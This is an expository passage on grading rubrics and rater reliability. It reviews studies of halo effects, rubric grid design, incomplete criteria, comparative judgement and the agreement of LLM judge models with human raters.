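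This is strong agreement for work as long and varied as a thesis, but all three teachers helped run the course, so outside examiners might agree less. With only 37 theses, the confidence interval for the ICC is 0.59 to 0.87. The 90% should also be compared with the agreement expected by chance, which depends on how many theses pass. If each teacher passed 90% of them at random, two teachers would still agree on 82% of the decisions.

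Experienced raters who share a rubric can still disagree. In *How Raters Differ*, Sollerman had six experienced teachers rate the reasoning, communication and method of 74 students in Swedish national oral mathematics tests. Exact agreement was low in all three test formats, and adjacent agreement was modest. Many of the differences were systematic, with some raters consistently scoring students higher than other raters did.

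How much disagreement a school can tolerate depends on how it uses the scores. Marin-Garcia and Santandreu-Mascarell argue that low reliability matters less in feedback on unfinished work, because teacher and student can discuss the judgement and correct it. There may be no such opportunity with a final grade.

### Why agreement isn't objectivity

Raters who agree closely when using a rubric can still share a bias. *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing* (Rezaei and Lovorn, 2010) shows how strong such a bias can be. The researchers wrote two essays in response to a question about economic globalisation. One was polished but didn't properly answer the question and cited no sources. The other answered every part and cited sources, but contained 20 deliberate errors of spelling, grammar and structure.

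More than 300 college students, many of them working teachers, each graded one of the essays out of 100, first without a rubric and then with one. With the rubric, the polished essay averaged 68.21 and the essay that answered the question averaged 58.77. The rubric gave only 10 points to mechanics, such as spelling and grammar, and mechanics accounted directly for only about 2.5 points of the gap. The polished essay also scored higher on organisation, on understanding of the argument and on the goals and implications of globalisation. For support and citation of sources, it got 8.65 of the 15 points, almost as many as the other essay (9.29), which had sources.

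The rubric didn't bring the graders' scores closer together either. In each of the four groups, the standard deviation rose, from between 10 and 13 points without the rubric to between 14 and 15 with it, perhaps because graders without a rubric fall back on familiar marks in the 70s. If so, part of their agreement without the rubric came from a shared grading habit and had little to do with the essay.

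The experiment has several weaknesses. The rubric always came second, so its effect is hard to separate from that of grading the essay again. Different people graded the two essays, and the researchers couldn't assign them to an essay at random. The preference for the polished essay came from the education students, while the business students scored both about the same with the rubric. The data also contain oddities, including a score of 22 out of 15 for citation and 467 sets of criterion scores from a reported 326 participants. The citation criterion also covered "support", so graders may have been justified in giving some credit to an essay without sources.

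Nearly all the graders lacked training with this rubric, so the researchers tried that next. Lovorn and Rezaei (2011), in *Assessing the Assessment*, gave 55 current and future teachers a two-hour workshop on designing and using rubrics, including common biases, and then had each of them grade one of the same essays. The average scores by criterion were:

| Criterion (points) | Polished essay, untrained | Polished essay, trained | Full answer with errors, untrained | Full answer with errors, trained |
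|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation (25) | 16.55 | 21.78 | 13.52 | 19.81 |
| Argument (25) | 17.86 | 16.11 | 15.43 | 21.52 |
| Goals and implications (25) | 18.15 | 16.82 | 16.05 | 20.81 |
| Citation (15) | 8.65 | 3.81 | 9.29 | 13.74 |
| Mechanics (10) | 7.00 | 8.70 | 4.47 | 7.22 |
| Total (100) | 68.21 | 67.28 | 58.77 | 83.11 |

The spread of the totals fell by about a third for both essays, and the trained graders put the essays in the right order. This is a gain in validity as well as reliability, although the comparison isn't entirely fair, because only the untrained graders included business students. The researchers had expected the trained graders to mark the polished essay down, but its total hardly changed and remained generous. It lost points for citation but gained them for organisation, and it still got about two-thirds of the points for goals and implications.

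Training doesn't always reduce the influence of surface features. Rezaei and Lovorn cite a 1984 study by Charney in which superficial characteristics of the writing strongly influenced readers despite their training. They also cite Kohn's observation that raters agree more easily on features such as spelling and organisation. Organisers who judge a training session only by how well raters agree have a reason to steer them towards such features. Raters who learn from exemplars also learn the biases of whoever scored them, and a judge model can pick up human biases in the same way if developers adjust it until its scores match human ones.

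These problems are hard to detect in ordinary student work. Rezaei and Lovorn acknowledge that their essays were an extreme case, since students who know a subject well usually write well too. For the same reason, a rater who looks only at the prose can agree fairly well with one who looks only at the content, and the halo effect can make their scores look even more reliable. The two raters would disagree mostly about students whose knowledge and writing differ in quality, such as those writing in a second language. If a class has only a few such students, overall agreement can stay high even when those students' scores are badly wrong.

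## How equal numbers of levels make criterion scores alike

Most analytic rubrics are grids, with the same number of levels for every criterion. The car essay rubric has four in each row. A grid is easy to write and read, but Humphry and Heldsinger point out that the equal numbers of levels are usually not based on a theory of learning. Raters may be able to distinguish seven stages of vocabulary but only three of paragraphing. Humphry and Heldsinger's research on a school writing test in Western Australia suggests that a grid can make the scores on different criteria more alike than the writing justifies.

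### Three peaks

Every year, about 200 trained raters marked roughly 87,000 stories by pupils in grades 3, 5, 7 and 9. The rubric had nine rows, made up of an overall "on-balance" judgement and eight narrower criteria, such as vocabulary and subject matter. Seven of the rows ran from 0 to 7, spelling from 0 to 5 and punctuation from 0 to 6, so the maximum total was 60.

The writing totals bunched around 9, 18 and 27, while results in reading and mathematics had no such peaks. The peaks matched the totals for scoring 1, 2 or 3 on all nine criteria, rather than the averages of the year groups. About 55% of pupils had the same score on at least seven of the nine criteria. The test was in effect sorting pupils into three broad groups. In one large high school, about 40% of pupils had totals between 25 and 29.

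The similarity between criterion scores looked like a halo effect. The psychologist Edward Thorndike coined the term in 1920 after reviewing ratings of men's intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability, which were all highly correlated. He concluded that raters thought of a man as generally good or inferior and let that feeling influence each judgement. Later accounts added that a single conspicuous feature can influence all the scores, and that raters can fail to tell the criteria apart. All three explanations concern the rater or the person rated, not the rubric.

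Similar scores can be accurate, since pupils who choose words well often build sentences well too. Jin and Chiu (2022), in *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater's illusory halo effects*, distinguish true halo, which comes from criteria that really are alike, from illusory halo, which comes from rater bias. A table of scores doesn't show which kind of halo produced it.

### The search for a cause

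Humphry and Heldsinger first suspected that the on-balance judgement was influencing the other scores, because the raters had to make it before scoring the other rows. They had 27 raters mark 632 scripts, with each rater scoring only one criterion. The pattern persisted even though nine different people scored each script, none of them knowing the others' scores.

The researchers concluded from this that a rater's general impression was not the main cause. The experiment does rule out raters carrying a score over from one row to the next. But nine people can each form the same impression of a story and base their one score on it, so general impressions could still have played a large part.

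Next they examined the wording of the level descriptors. Level 2 for form of writing required a beginning and a complication, while level 2 for text organisation required two or more connected ideas. A story that meets the first description almost inevitably meets the second. The assessment researcher Royce Sadler had described this kind of overlap in 2009. They rewrote the descriptors to remove such overlaps but kept the same number of levels for most criteria. When 20 raters marked 300 scripts with this version, the apparent halo effect shrank only modestly.

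Humphry and Heldsinger suggest that giving every criterion the same number of levels causes problems because that number will be wrong for some criteria. If a criterion has more levels than raters can tell apart, they may repeat the score from another criterion or fall back on their overall judgement. If it has too few, they can't record differences they see.

Two simulations tested parts of this explanation. In the first, raters tended to repeat scores across criteria with equal numbers of levels, and the three peaks appeared. In the second, raters had no such tendency, but the levels of different criteria corresponded in difficulty, and the anomalies didn't appear. The peaks therefore seem to require raters who repeat scores, although a simulation can't show why real raters do so.

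Finally, the test's English assessment team wrote a new rubric. They compared about 100 sample scripts, described the differences in quality they could see on each criterion, and let the number of levels follow from that. The two rubrics had these rows, although neighbouring entries don't always correspond:

| Original rubric | Scores | New rubric | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-balance judgement | 0–7 | On-balance judgement | 0–6 |
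| Spelling | 0–5 | Spelling | 0–5 |
| Vocabulary | 0–7 | Vocabulary | 0–6 |
| Sentence control | 0–7 | Sentence structure | 0–6 |
| Punctuation | 0–6 | Punctuation of sentences | 0–2 |
| Form of writing | 0–7 | Punctuation within sentences | 0–3 |
| Subject matter | 0–7 | Narrative structure | 0–4 |
| Text organisation | 0–7 | Paragraphing | 0–2 |
| Purpose and audience | 0–7 | Characterisation and setting | 0–3 |
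| | | Ideas | 0–5 |
| Total | 0–60 | Total | 0–42 |

With the new rubric, the scores of about 72,000 pupils formed a smooth distribution with a single peak. The distribution had three peaks in each of the five years before the change and was smooth in each of the three years after it.

### Why the less reliable rubric may be the better one

The index of reliability fell slightly, from about 0.96 with the original rubric to about 0.94 with the new one. This index estimates how much of the spread in pupils' results reflects real differences between them rather than measurement error. It assumes that each row of the rubric provides separate evidence, which is false if raters repeat their scores from row to row.

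Cronbach's alpha, a simpler index of the same kind, shows the problem. For n rows with an average correlation of r between them, its standardised form is:

alpha = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the true correlation between nine aspects of writing is 0.60, alpha is 5.4 / 5.8 = 0.93. A halo effect that raises the correlation to 0.75 increases alpha to 6.75 / 7 = 0.96, although the raters have learned nothing more about the pupils. If they copied a single score for each pupil into all nine rows, alpha would be 1.

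Humphry and Heldsinger therefore warn against reading the higher figure as a sign that the original rubric was more reliable. The index could also have fallen because Grade 9 pupils took the original test but not the new one, and a narrower range of ability lowers this kind of index even if the marking is just as good.

As evidence of validity, the researchers cite a separate study in which 20 judges each compared about 100 pairs of scripts and chose the better script in each pair. Scores calculated from these choices correlated at 0.921 with scores from the new rubric. A tendency to repeat scores across rows can't have affected the judges' choices, because they had no rows to fill in. The rubric's total therefore ranks pupils much as experienced readers would. But a total made up entirely of general impressions might do that too, so the correlation doesn't show that the separate scores for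 ideas or punctuation measure those qualities. The researchers also give no matching correlation for the original rubric, so it's unclear how much the new one improved the ranking.

### Was it the number of levels?

The three years of smooth results make a chance difference between cohorts unlikely. But the new rubric changed more than the number of levels. It had ten rows instead of nine, included several new criteria, and took its descriptors from pupils' scripts rather than from the state's curriculum framework. The original rubric didn't have the same number of levels in every row either, because spelling and punctuation were exceptions. The trial with 300 scripts suggests that overlapping wording was only a small part of the problem, but nobody tested the same criteria with different numbers of levels.

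A smooth distribution is also weaker evidence than it looks. A rater might judge only the overall quality of a story, from 0 to 100, and derive every score from that. On a grid with three criteria scored from 0 to 3, this rater would move up a level on all three at 25, 50 and 75. The only possible totals would be 0, 3, 6 and 9, so the distribution would have peaks.

If the same rater instead uses three criteria with two, three and five levels, again evenly spaced, the first score goes up at 50, the second at 33 and 67, and the third at 20, 40, 60 and 80. The total can now be any whole number from 0 to 7, without gaps, even though the rater still hasn't judged the criteria separately.

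Unequal levels can therefore make totals finer without making the criterion scores more independent. Humphry and Heldsinger call the shape of the distribution a symptom and say the real problem is how often raters repeat scores. They report that rater feedback and a close look at the scoring patterns suggested more independent judgements under the new rubric, but they give no figure comparable to the 55%. They also acknowledge that they haven't shown that the findings generalise.

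### Halo with unequal levels

The most direct challenge came from one of the two researchers. Australia's national tests, known as NAPLAN, adopted a writing rubric based on the new one. Its ten criteria have different numbers of levels, from audience, scored 0–6, to paragraphing in persuasive writing, scored 0–3. In *Review of the NAPLAN marking rubrics for Narrative and Persuasive Writing*, Humphry (2020) found that markers still strongly tended to give certain combinations of scores.

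The evidence came from trial scripts that two people had marked. If a combination of scores reflects only the writing, it should be about as common when one marker gives both scores as when each score comes from a different marker. In persuasive writing, the combination of a 6 for audience and a 5 for ideas was 1.9 times as common when both scores came from the same marker. For a 5 for vocabulary and a 6 for spelling, the ratio was 2.0.

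There was no grid here, so a grid could not have caused the repeated scores. Humphry doesn't settle on a cause. Overall impressions seem most likely to him, but he also mentions time pressure, the mental effort of applying ten criteria, and markers' familiarity with common combinations. He found little clear overlap between the descriptors. He concedes that different raters could have formed similar overall judgements in the earlier experiment, where each rater scored one criterion.

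The review doesn't compare the strength of these habits with their strength under the original rubric, so unequal levels may still have helped, but they clearly weren't enough. Humphry recommended using fewer criteria, perhaps with a single one for most of the choices an author makes, such as ideas and text structure. He also recommended scoring those choices holistically for the strongest writers. When markers liked a script by one of these writers, they tended to raise several scores at once, which probably exaggerated the differences between pupils.

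An earlier experiment gives a better idea of how much raters contribute. In *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012) had raters score 2,000 essays by seventh-grade pupils on development, organisation, voice and conventions, each from 0 to 3. Four groups of 40 raters each scored a different criterion, and a fifth group of 40 scored all four. Correlations between criteria ranged from 0.42 to 0.63 when separate groups scored them, and from 0.55 to 0.75 when the same raters scored all four.

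Every criterion had four levels in both conditions, so the number of levels can't explain the increase in similarity between criterion scores. More accurate marking doesn't explain it either, because two raters who scored all four criteria agreed less on each one than two raters who scored only that criterion. The researchers didn't assign raters to groups at random, but the groups reached similar standards in training.

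The correlations remained substantial even when different people scored each criterion. Some of this must be true halo. Using a statistical model, the researchers also found variation common to all four criteria that seemed to come from the scoring itself, even with separate raters, which surprised them. This variation might come partly from equal numbers of levels or from impressions that different raters share, but the experiment wasn't designed to distinguish between these sources.

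Jansen and colleagues (2021) changed the writing instead of the scoring procedure. They manipulated the spelling errors in four essays by learners of English and had 51 trainee teachers assess them. The errors lowered ratings of almost every quality of the text, including those unrelated to spelling. In a second study, warning participants about this bias reduced it. Because the researchers controlled the errors, these results are firmer evidence of illusory halo than any correlation between scores. They also show that raters can produce a halo effect even when the structure of a rubric doesn't contribute to it.

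### Halo in judge models

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured halo in 12 judge models that scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school exam on five criteria. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to account for the quality of each essay, the severity of each judge and the difficulty of each criterion, then checked whether the remaining variation in a judge's scores was correlated across criteria. The average correlation was 0.26, with a range of 0.15 to 0.49 depending on the judge.

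Scoring each criterion separately had failed in Western Australia but worked better here. For six of the cheaper models, asking about each criterion in a separate call cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell in five of the six. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls as its main method for the same reason. With separate calls, the model cannot see the scores it has just given, but it can still rely on the same internal judgement of quality each time.

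It is unclear whether judge models have a stronger halo effect than people. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that they might, but it used different essays and criteria for the models and the humans. When both scored the same English essays on the same criteria, no model had a stronger halo effect than the more affected human rater. The measure is also unstable, giving the same human raters values of 0.00 to 0.26 when they were analysed alone and 0.36 to 0.59 when they were analysed together with the models. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) proposed a moratorium on using such indices as outcome measures in applied research because they confound true and illusory halo.

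All five criteria in the Brazilian rubric have six levels, so these results can't show whether equal numbers of levels make criterion scores more alike. A researcher could easily test this with judge models by editing essays in ways that should affect one criterion but not the others, then scoring the same essays on the same criteria while varying only the number of levels.

Some developers do choose the number of levels by experiment, but their aim is agreement between judges. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models use long-term memories, compared scales of five to ten points on 30 samples with three judge models. It uses five points for two kinds of failure because the judges agreed best on that scale, and three points for the helpful use of memories because its outcomes were coarser. Five was the shortest scale tested, so the judges were more likely to agree on it by chance.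 High agreement also doesn't show that the judges could tell five levels apart.

Unequal levels also affect the weights. In the new Western Australian rubric, vocabulary can add up to 6 points to the total but paragraphing only 2. Rescaling both to the same maximum would remove that difference, but each step in paragraphing would then count three times as much as a step in vocabulary. In an extreme case, the printed scale for creativity of content in the Korean rubric that Park and Han studied offers only 0 or 10 points, so a single decision controls a quarter of the 40 points for content. Readers sometimes wanted finer distinctions, and 47 of their 1,440 scores across all criteria fell between the printed values.

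## What fixed criteria leave out

A rubric's total can reflect only the qualities that have a row, even if raters score every row independently. For instance, the essay that blames delivery vans gets no credit for its originality under the example rubric. Critics of rubrics consider such omissions unavoidable, while defenders reply that there is little evidence of harm.

### Sadler's argument

Royce Sadler made the critics' case in 2009, in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* and related work. He argues that any list of criteria is a sample from a larger pool, and for writing he cites more than 50 criteria. Nobody could score 50 rows for every essay, so whoever writes the rubric has to choose a few before seeing the work.

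A brilliant piece of work may not excel on every criterion in the example rubric. An essay with the best argument in the class, adequate evidence and careless prose might score 4, 3 and 2. Its total of 9 is no higher than that of an essay that is solid on every criterion.

Raters may also notice an important quality only while marking, when it is too late to add it to the rubric. Moskal and Leydens advise saving the new criterion for the next version, but that doesn't help the student whose work prompted it.

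Criteria also overlap. The argument row of the example rubric requires relevant reasons, and the evidence row requires facts that bear on those reasons. If an essay's reasons are vague, it is hard to tell whether the facts bear on them, so the essay can lose points in both rows for one weakness. Some qualities also can't be usefully described. For example, a teacher may recognise a writer's good sense of audience without being able to write a level descriptor that would help anyone else recognise it.

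Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011), in *Mark my words*, quote Sadler's two main complaints: preset criteria leave out nuances of expert judgement, and a simple rule for combining them can't represent how experts use them. Together, these complaints suggest a two-part test of whether a list is sufficient:

- No quality outside the list should change a knowledgeable reader's judgement of the work.
- The scoring rule should rank works as that reader would after considering the listed qualities together.

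The delivery vans alone are enough for the example rubric to fail the first part, and it can fail the second as well. Suppose an essay's whole case rests on a figure showing that shops in a neighbouring town gained customers after a ban, and the student made the figure up. The essay gets a 4 for argument because its reasons are relevant and it answers the main objection. It gets a 3 for evidence because its other facts are accurate, and a 4 for language. The total is 11 out of 12, even though the essay's case has no real support.

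*SoK* (2026), a review of ways to grade written legal answers, describes a similar result from a Polish study. Language models wrote three judgments for the exam for Poland's public-procurement appeals board. The examining committee failed all three for cardinal errors, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. A judge model that had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them 85 to 90. The criteria aren't necessarily to blame, since the judge model may have overlooked the errors. But examiners can decide that one error outweighs everything else, which a sum of points allows only if somebody wrote that exception in advance.

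Adding criteria to a rubric helps with the first part of the test but can make the second part harder to meet. With 50 equally weighted criteria, each would count for 2% of the total score, so a single outstanding or disastrous quality would hardly affect it. Going from three criteria to 50 would also raise the number of pairs that might overlap from three to 1,225.

In their survey of rubrics for language models, Chen and colleagues describe a mathematical version of the argument, which Gupta and colleagues proved in 2025. For any finite, fixed set of criteria, there is some possible measure of true quality with which the rubric's scores have no correlation at all. The reason is easy to see for a weighted sum, whose covariance with a target y is:

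cov(total, y) = w₁ × cov(x₁, y) + … + wₙ × cov(xₙ, y)

If a target y is unrelated to every criterion in a rubric, the rubric's score is unrelated to y too, whatever the weights. Chen and colleagues conclude that fixed rubrics are bound to fail across tasks, but the theorem shows only that such a target exists. A teacher who marks one kind of essay isn't interested in arbitrary targets, and good qualities in writing tend to occur together, so a rubric with no row for originality still measures some of it indirectly.

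### When a less reliable score is better

A rubric that covers more of the construct often requires more judgement, so raters may agree less. A standard formula in test theory shows when this is a price worth paying:

correlation of the score with the target = correlation of what the score measures with the target × √reliability

"What the score measures" means the average a piece of work would get from a very large number of comparable ratings. The formula assumes that the remaining errors are random and unrelated to that average.

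Suppose the target is the ability to argue a case. A narrow rubric counts reasons and sources, and a broader one asks how good they are. The figures below are invented for illustration:

| | What it measures, correlated with the target | Reliability | Score, correlated with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow rubric | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.70 × √0.95 = 0.68 |
| Broad rubric | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 × √0.80 = 0.80 |

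The broad rubric's score is less reliable but correlates more strongly with the target. Even perfect reliability would raise the narrow rubric's correlation with the target only to 0.70. The ranking reverses if the broad rubric's reliability falls below about 0.57, or if its reliability stays at 0.80 but what it measures correlates with the target at less than about 0.76.

Adding raters can change which rubric's scores correlate better with the target. If a single rater using the broad rubric had a reliability of only 0.50, the score would correlate with the target at 0.64, below the narrow rubric's 0.68. Averaging two independent raters would raise the broad rubric's correlation to 0.73, but the narrow rubric's only to 0.69. More ratings reduce random error but don't capture a quality the rubric omits. Running the same judge model twice is less useful than adding an independent rater, because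 any error that recurs in both runs remains in the average.

Schools and AI developers usually know a rubric's reliability but not its correlation with the target, because estimating that correlation requires an independent measure of the construct. If they compared these two rubrics on reliability alone, they would choose the less valid one.

### Panadero and Jonsson's reply

Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, examined 93 excerpts from 27 publications that criticised rubrics. They found that, with few exceptions, the evidence for the criticisms was neither direct nor strong. Several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience. Many had a narrow idea of rubrics, often assuming that teachers use them only for high-stakes tests or final grades.

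The review's abstract counts six broad themes. Campbell and Bokhove, in *Revitalising rubrics*, a sympathetic summary for teachers, list five:

| Criticism | Reply |
|---|---|
| Rubrics over-standardise assessment and narrow the curriculum | High stakes cause these distortions, and standardisation matters less in feedback |
| Students do only what the criteria require | Studies tend to show students using rubrics to understand expectations and manage their learning |
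| Rubrics are too simple an intervention to work | Some evidence suggests that simple uses can work, even with untrained teachers |
| Criteria are imprecise and incomplete, and some defy description | Most of these criticisms rest on Sadler's 2009 work, which is mainly anecdotal |
| Criteria ignore the context of the assessment | The criticism lacks empirical backing, and designers can fit a rubric to its purpose |

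The first reply works well for feedback. A teacher discussing a draft can praise the point about delivery vans even if the rubric has no row for it. But the reply offers little reassurance about final grades, or about benchmarks and training rewards for AI, where the score determines what happens next. If high stakes distort assessment, they may still do so through a fixed list of criteria.

The lack of evidence is also hard to interpret, because few researchers seem to have studied how often omitted criteria change a grade. Reddy and Andrade found little research on the validity of rubrics in general. Part of Sadler's argument doesn't depend on experiments, since a rubric that uses three criteria from a pool of 50 must leave out 47.

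Ordinary data can hide the effect of a missing criterion. Suppose the true quality of an essay is the sum of four equally important qualities, and a rubric measures three of them without error. The rubric's total correlates with true quality at 0.98 if the four qualities correlate with each other at 0.60, and at 0.87 even if they are unrelated. Researchers who looked only at the correlation for a whole class would find little wrong. The missing criterion mainly affects students whose originality is out of line with the rest of their work, and these are the students the critics worry about. The review therefore gives good reason to doubt that rubrics misjudge most students, but little evidence about how they treat unusual work.

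### How assessors use criteria

Sadler's argument assumes that experts' judgements involve more than a list of criteria. Bloxham and colleagues tested a similar idea by asking 12 lecturers at two English universities to think aloud as they marked two assignments each. In almost every case, the lecturer reached a holistic decision, and none added up marks for separate elements. Many first placed the work in a grade band, such as upper second class, then read on to check the band and settle on an exact mark.

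Seven lecturers mentioned criteria while marking, and six consulted a written guide. Five of those six taught on teacher-education courses. Lecturers mostly used the written criteria at the end, to refine or justify a mark. When they used criteria earlier, they tended to check that a required element was present rather than judge how good it was.

Some lecturers went beyond the criteria. One gave a student credit for discussing a topic the criteria didn't mention, and another thought the descriptor for an upper second demanded too little. Two-thirds of the lecturers compared students' work with each other, although the published criteria were supposed to set the standard. One of them decided after marking the second assignment that the first deserved a higher mark.

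Asking lecturers to mark two assignments may have encouraged these comparisons, and thinking aloud may have changed how they marked. The 12 lecturers were volunteers, mainly from teacher education and the humanities. More importantly, the study had no independent measure of quality, so it doesn't show that their holistic judgements were better than rubric scores would have been. Lecturers who are free to reward an insight the criteria don't list can also give a minor fault too much weight. One lecturer severely limited the mark for otherwise first-class work because it had no bibliography.

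More detailed criteria may not remove these differences. Bloxham, den-Outer and Hudson conclude from another study that some variability is inevitable because judgements at this level are complex, intuitive and partly tacit. They add that the meaning of criteria is rarely beyond dispute.

*Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* (2019) examined the same problem with much more data. Markers in a British university department chose a level for each criterion but still decided the overall mark holistically. The researchers analysed 3,436 results from essay questions in second- and third-year exams. They used random forests, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate how much each criterion mattered to the marks. They compared these estimates with the weights staff thought the criteria should have.

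The two rankings of the most important criteria differed within and between years. The decision trees also suggested that a criterion's role could vary with the level of achievement, as Sadler would expect. A weighted sum can't represent this, because a criterion's weight is the same for every student.

It is less clear which weights are right. Markers who chose an overall mark first may have filled in the criteria to match, in which case the estimates are weak evidence of how they reached it. It is also difficult to estimate the importance of each criterion when the scores rise and fall together. But the results suggest that experts' stated weights may not reflect how they mark.

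### Requirements missing from rubrics written by models

Experts who can't list everything they value can still recognise some omissions, but a developer who asks a language model to write the rubric may have no expert to do so. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) examines this problem in due diligence, the checking of documents for risks before a company signs a deal. GPT-5.6 Sol read the instructions and source documents for each task and wrote criteria for judging the finished work. The researchers compared these with the 58 to 73 criteria that senior practitioners wrote for each task.

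They tested four tasks of three types. Criteria from a single call to the model covered 78% of the practitioners' requirements, averaged over the three types. Coverage was lowest, at 66%, for a review of corporate governance. A wider search raised the average to 87%. It asked for criteria directly and also searched the documents by contract clause, by names that recurred across documents and by stated fact. Each of these three new methods added 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more criteria with the existing methods added at most 1.5.

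The wider search produced 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task, far too many for a practical rubric. The researchers therefore ranked them automatically, without using the practitioners' list. For comparison, they also picked criteria with the list in hand, choosing at each step the one that covered the most remaining requirements:

| Criteria kept | Coverage with automatic ranking | Coverage when choosing with the experts' list |
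|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 45% |
| 30 | 24% | 82% |
| 60 | 35% | 88% |
| 200 | 72% | 88% |

A rubric of 60 criteria could have covered everything the full pool covered, but the automatic ranking left most of it out. The ranking favoured criteria that closely resembled others in the pool. It could therefore fill the rubric with variations on common requirements and discard a requirement that appeared only once, even if an expert would consider it essential. Two methods that used a language model to shorten the list did worse on a combined measure of coverage and relevance.

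The exact figures are uncertain because GPT-5.6 Sol also matched its own criteria to the practitioners', and no human checked the matches. The practitioners' lists are also samples, so a rubric that covered everything on them could still be incomplete. A criterion that matched none of theirs might have been a useful addition.

### Criteria that don't predict the outcome

A rubric can also include criteria that have little to do with the purpose of the score. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks for this using sales at a Chinese matchmaking service, whose consultants try to sell subscriptions to parents seeking partners for their adult children. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 conversations between parents and human consultants on seven criteria, each from 1 to 5. In 25 of the cases, the parent had bought a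 subscription.

| Criterion | Correlation with purchase |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the parent needs | 0.368 |
| Judging when to advance or pause | 0.354 |
| Empathy | 0.178 |
| Accuracy about the product | 0.156 |
| Handling objections | 0.143 |
| Consistency with the brand | 0.138 |
| Remembering the conversation | 0.018 |
| Weighted total | 0.272 |

Only the first two correlations were statistically significant after correction for testing seven criteria. In their survey of rubrics, Chen, Han and colleagues describe some criteria as strongly correlated with the outcome, but a correlation of 0.37 is moderate at best.

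The total correlated less with purchase than either of the two best criteria, perhaps because the other five diluted it. The researchers didn't test whether this difference was more than chance. When they gave pacing 40% of the weight and memory none, the total's correlation rose to 0.351. They had chosen those weights after a pilot with 14 conversations, so the 60 new conversations were a partly independent test.

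In the pilot, conversations with higher scores appeared to lead to fewer sales. But the pilot included both human and AI consultants, and the AI consultants scored well on memory but sold nothing. Among the human consultants alone, higher scores went with more sales.

The data don't establish their claim that the remaining weakness comes from the choice and weighting of criteria and would affect any judge using the rubric. The attenuation formula shows that unreliable memory scores would also correlate weakly with purchase, even if memory mattered. The judge model also scored completed conversations, so signs of an approaching sale may have influenced how it scored the consultant's pacing.

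Whether a customer buys is an objective outcome, but it isn't the same as the quality of the service. A consultant who gives accurate information may lose a sale that a misleading one would have made. The weights that best predict sales would be appropriate for a score meant to predict sales, but not necessarily for one meant to measure good service.

### Comparing instead of scoring

The main alternative to a list of criteria is comparative judgement, in which a rater sees two pieces of work and picks the better one. A statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers work A to work B depends on the difference between their quality values, a and b:

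P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Two works of equal quality each win half the time. A work that is one unit better than the other should win 73% of the time, and one that is two units better should win 88% of the time. The program finds the quality values that best fit the recorded choices.

Raters who compare pieces of work in pairs can take the point about delivery vans into account even if nobody foresaw it, and they can let a fatal error outweigh everything else. In Western Australia, pairwise comparisons and the revised writing rubric produced very similar rankings (a correlation of 0.921). But the two methods disagreed in the legal experiment by Yang and colleagues, where lawyers' choices between pairs recovered the intended order of quality far better than their rubric scores did.

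Further analysis of that experiment helps explain why the rubrics did poorly. When the researchers compared answers of different intended quality on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties, so most criteria did not separate a given pair. This fits Chen, Han and colleagues' observation in their survey that criteria based only on whether something is present can separate poor answers from acceptable ones but do little to distinguish good answers from excellent ones.

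The scoring rule also mattered, at least for GPT-5.4 as a judge. It awarded more positive points to better answers but also deducted more from them for faults, which cancelled out much of the difference. Without deductions, its rubric scores matched the intended order much more closely. Removing deductions made little difference for the lawyers.

The rubrics may also have measured different qualities from the ones the experiment varied. The researchers told the model that wrote the answers how much depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgement and nuance to show, but the legal experts hadn't written their rubrics to measure those six qualities.

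However, comparisons have their own source of construct-irrelevant variance, which is answer length. The better answers in the experiment were usually longer, so the researchers regenerated the weaker answer in 300 further pairs to reverse which answer was longer, then had lawyers judge them. Under certain assumptions about how length affects choices, about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better answers was associated with length. Removing that share of the preference would lower the original win rate from 66.9% to about 56%, close to the 54.2% for rubrics. But this calculation overcorrects the comparisons if thorough legal work needs more words, and it makes no similar correction to the rubric scores.

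*SoK* reports that judge models favour longer answers in comparisons and that the order of the two answers can affect their choice. But it also cites studies in which comparisons worked better than absolute scores for essays and were harder to manipulate with stock phrases.

Comparing answers isn't always quicker than scoring them with a rubric, either. In the legal experiment, a comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes and a rubric score took 4.7, but only three answers were ranked at a time. A class of 30 essays contains 435 possible pairs, and even if each essay appeared in only ten comparisons, the teacher would have to make 150. At the speeds in the legal experiment, that would take nearly five hours, compared with less than two and a half to score each essay once with a rubric.

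The teacher would end up with a ranking but no explanation. A student who asked why an essay came 20th would learn only that raters had preferred others. The ranking also wouldn't show whether the 20th essay deserved to pass, unless the comparisons included essays of a known standard. The two tired raters in the opening example would have preferred the elegant essay, but nobody could tell from such choices alone whether raters had rewarded the arguments or the prose.

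Yang and colleagues suggest using a rubric to guide comparisons rather than to assign points. Raters would know what to look for but could still decide how much it matters in a particular case. The evidence so far is limited. *SoK* cites a study of US law exams in which a judge model that used a rubric to compare answers did about as well as one that used it to score them. According to the review, nobody has yet tested comparisons against anchor answers in which the judge must also give a reason for each criterion.

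## How closely AI scores match human scores

Researchers usually test a judge model by comparing its scores with those of human raters. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 studies that did this between January 2022 and August 2025. It records quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the chance-corrected measure that penalises large disagreements most, for 38 of them, with values ranging from 0.00 to 0.97.

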